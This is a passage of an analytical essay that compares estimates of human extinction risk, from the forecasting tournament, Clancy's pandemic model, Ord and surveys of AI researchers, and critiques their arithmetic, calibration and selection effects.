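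When the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI risk with total risk in the 2026 survey, it avoided this problem by calculating each person's ratio and then taking the median. Doing the same for extinction and catastrophe would give a much better estimate of how likely people think a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

The experts' pathogen figures need particular caution. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialized in biological risk. Eight of them were graduate students, and only seven of them answered the final survey. Clancy's copy of the results lists the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens as 4 per cent, not 3, which would lower the ratio from a third to a quarter.

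### If many people could engineer a pandemic

Forecasters in the tournament said what they expected to happen, not what would follow if a dangerous technology spread. The economist Matt Clancy comes closer to estimating the latter with a model that uses their forecasts. He assumes that at some point many more groups, or even individuals, become able to make deadly viruses, and the yearly risk then jumps to a higher level. He looks for a date and size of the jump that fit the forecasts.

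His model concerns engineered pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity. In his preferred version, the superforecasters' answers imply that the yearly chance of such a pandemic doubles around 2038, from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent, while the experts' answers imply that it roughly triples around 2037, from 0.18 to 0.53 per cent.

To find the chance that such a pandemic kills everyone, Clancy starts with the forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. He adjusts them for the possibility that AI will have transformed the world, or something else will have ended it, before then. He spreads the result over the years after the jump and divides by the yearly chance of a pandemic:

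- Superforecasters: 0.00016% ÷ 0.08% = 0.2%
- Experts: 0.0229% ÷ 0.58% = 3.9%

In the second calculation, he mistakenly divides by 0.58 per cent. His own formula gives 0.53 per cent, so the correct result is 4.3 per cent.

A bigger problem is that Clancy keeps the pandemic rate at its new level until 2100, while the experts' forecasts imply that it falls after 2050. His rate would produce about a 30 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100, twice the experts' own forecast even after his adjustments. This makes each pandemic look less likely to cause extinction than the experts seem to think. Dividing their 2100 forecast for extinction (1 per cent) by their forecast for a pandemic (10.25 per cent) gives about a 10 per cent chance of extinction per pandemic. The same calculation gives 0.25 per cent for the superforecasters, close to Clancy's result.

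These percentages start from a threshold of 1 per cent dead instead of 10, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

Clancy's model shows how much the spread of biotechnology would raise the risk of extinction if these forecasters were right. If the risk after the jump lasted for a century, the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens would be about 2.3 per cent on the experts' figures and 0.016 per cent on the superforecasters'. The model isn't evidence that the spread of biotechnology raises this risk, since Clancy assumes that nobody can make an extinction-causing pathogen before the jump.

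After Clancy's adjustment for AI, the experts' forecasts imply that the yearly pandemic risk falls from about 0.4 per cent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 per cent afterwards. The experts seem to expect at least partial stabilization, but this is weak evidence because there were so few of them.

### Older estimates and what they count

Some widely quoted estimates are much higher than the tournament's, but they don't all cover the same outcome. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe by about 2120, not for extinction alone. It includes 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

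In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate those risks. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100, not counting lesser catastrophes, was 19 per cent. The median for a superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people was 5 per cent, as Hadshar notes, and the median for AI causing extinction was also 5 per cent. Taken at face value, these answers imply that such an AI would kill either fewer than a billion people or everyone.

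In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the survey's question about AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question also covers outcomes in which machines take control of the world but leave people alive, so these figures aren't estimates of extinction alone.

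| Source | What it counts | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 2100 | 19% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| XPT experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 6% |
| XPT superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 1% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from AI only | No date | 5% |

None of the estimates in the table is above 20 per cent.

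### The dispute over one in thirty

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered pathogens. Thorstad thinks Ord's estimate is far too high. In a series of essays on exaggerated risks, he accepts that laboratories have leaked germs, that governments have run large weapons programmes and that biotechnology is getting cheaper. He argues that these facts are reasons to fear deadly pandemics but fall well short of showing that one could destroy humanity's future. To do that, a disease would have to be extraordinarily lethal and infectious, and would still have to reach people in remote places.

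Ord's category is broader than extinction and his deadline is 20 years later, which explains a little of the factor of 330. These differences could explain all of it only if nearly all his risk came from collapses without recovery, which many researchers consider unlikely. The tournament's biological experts were closer to Ord, giving extinction a 1 per cent chance, about a third of his figure. But that is the median of seven people, some of whom the organizers recruited because they already studied existential risk.

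People who believe the risk is high also say that they can't safely publish their best evidence, which is a reasonable worry. Williams reports that the tournament's organizers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main discussion for this reason, and asked them only in private surveys without written explanations. As a result, outsiders can't check the reasoning behind those numbers. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the estimate of one in thirty, although it doesn't show that the true figure is as low as one in 10,000.

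Some of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Yet they gave an 8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people, by the same date. Laboratory accidents could explain part of the gap. Williams suggests that the experts may also have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI, or may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen.

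### Whether good forecasters are good at this

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within about two years. No one has, or ever will have, a record of predicting human extinction. If humanity survives the century, that outcome will be consistent with both a 1 per cent and a 6 per cent forecast of extinction.

The next best test is whether people who did well on the tournament's short-term questions were more or less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 questions, out of 172, that were settled first and found no relationship between accuracy and worry about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule is a poor guide to rare disasters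 because it seems very accurate until one happens.

AI progress surprised both the superforecasters and the experts, but it surprised the superforecasters more. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

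*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In another surprise, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, according to Live Science. This is consistent with the forecast, but it happened 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

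After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human workers cheaply in every job would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, according to Hadshar. If participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve, correcting that mistake could therefore multiply their estimates of the risk by three or four. Much faster progress than in that scenario could raise the estimates further, and people who misjudged how quickly AI would improve may also have misjudged how dangerous it would be.

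Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers provides even weaker evidence. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom know one another, and this doesn't show that those answers are right.

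### Very small probabilities

People struggle to tell one very small chance from another. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent during the tournament, even though the teams never discussed that question. A tenfold drop in a few months suggests that the exact number means little.

Forecasts of nuclear war are also inconsistent. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace* reports that two years later superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed more than 10 million people by 2045. Over the same period, a war that kills more than 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills more than 800 million. The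 earlier deadline and the change of participants may explain some of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it.

The form of the question can matter even more. The organizers also surveyed the public, asking some people for percentages and others for odds such as "1 in 1,000". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the answers in odds were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts had usually formed a view beforehand and superforecasters were more used to such numbers. Those differences plausibly make both groups less sensitive to the format, but even a much smaller effect could turn an estimate of 1 per cent into 0.01 per cent.

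### Who gets asked

People who think extinction is a serious danger are more likely to study it and to take part in a long tournament about it. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that the answers reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of a particular technology.

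Before a Harvard event on AI risk, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at about 50 per cent on average, roughly three times the AI researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. It also mentions slight differences in the surveys' wording and the more than two years of AI progress between them.

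Cremer and Kemp object that a small community with similar backgrounds and moral views has done much of the defining and estimating of these risks, and they want a wider range of people involved. Involving more people might cancel out some shared biases. But a more varied group could also produce a higher estimate, a lower one or a wider range of estimates, and like the present experts, it would have no experience of human extinction to draw on.

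Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such estimates in 2020, including surveys, models and individual opinions. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often repeat numbers from badly conducted studies when better methods exist. Repetition can also make estimates look more independent than they are. The 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5 per cent.
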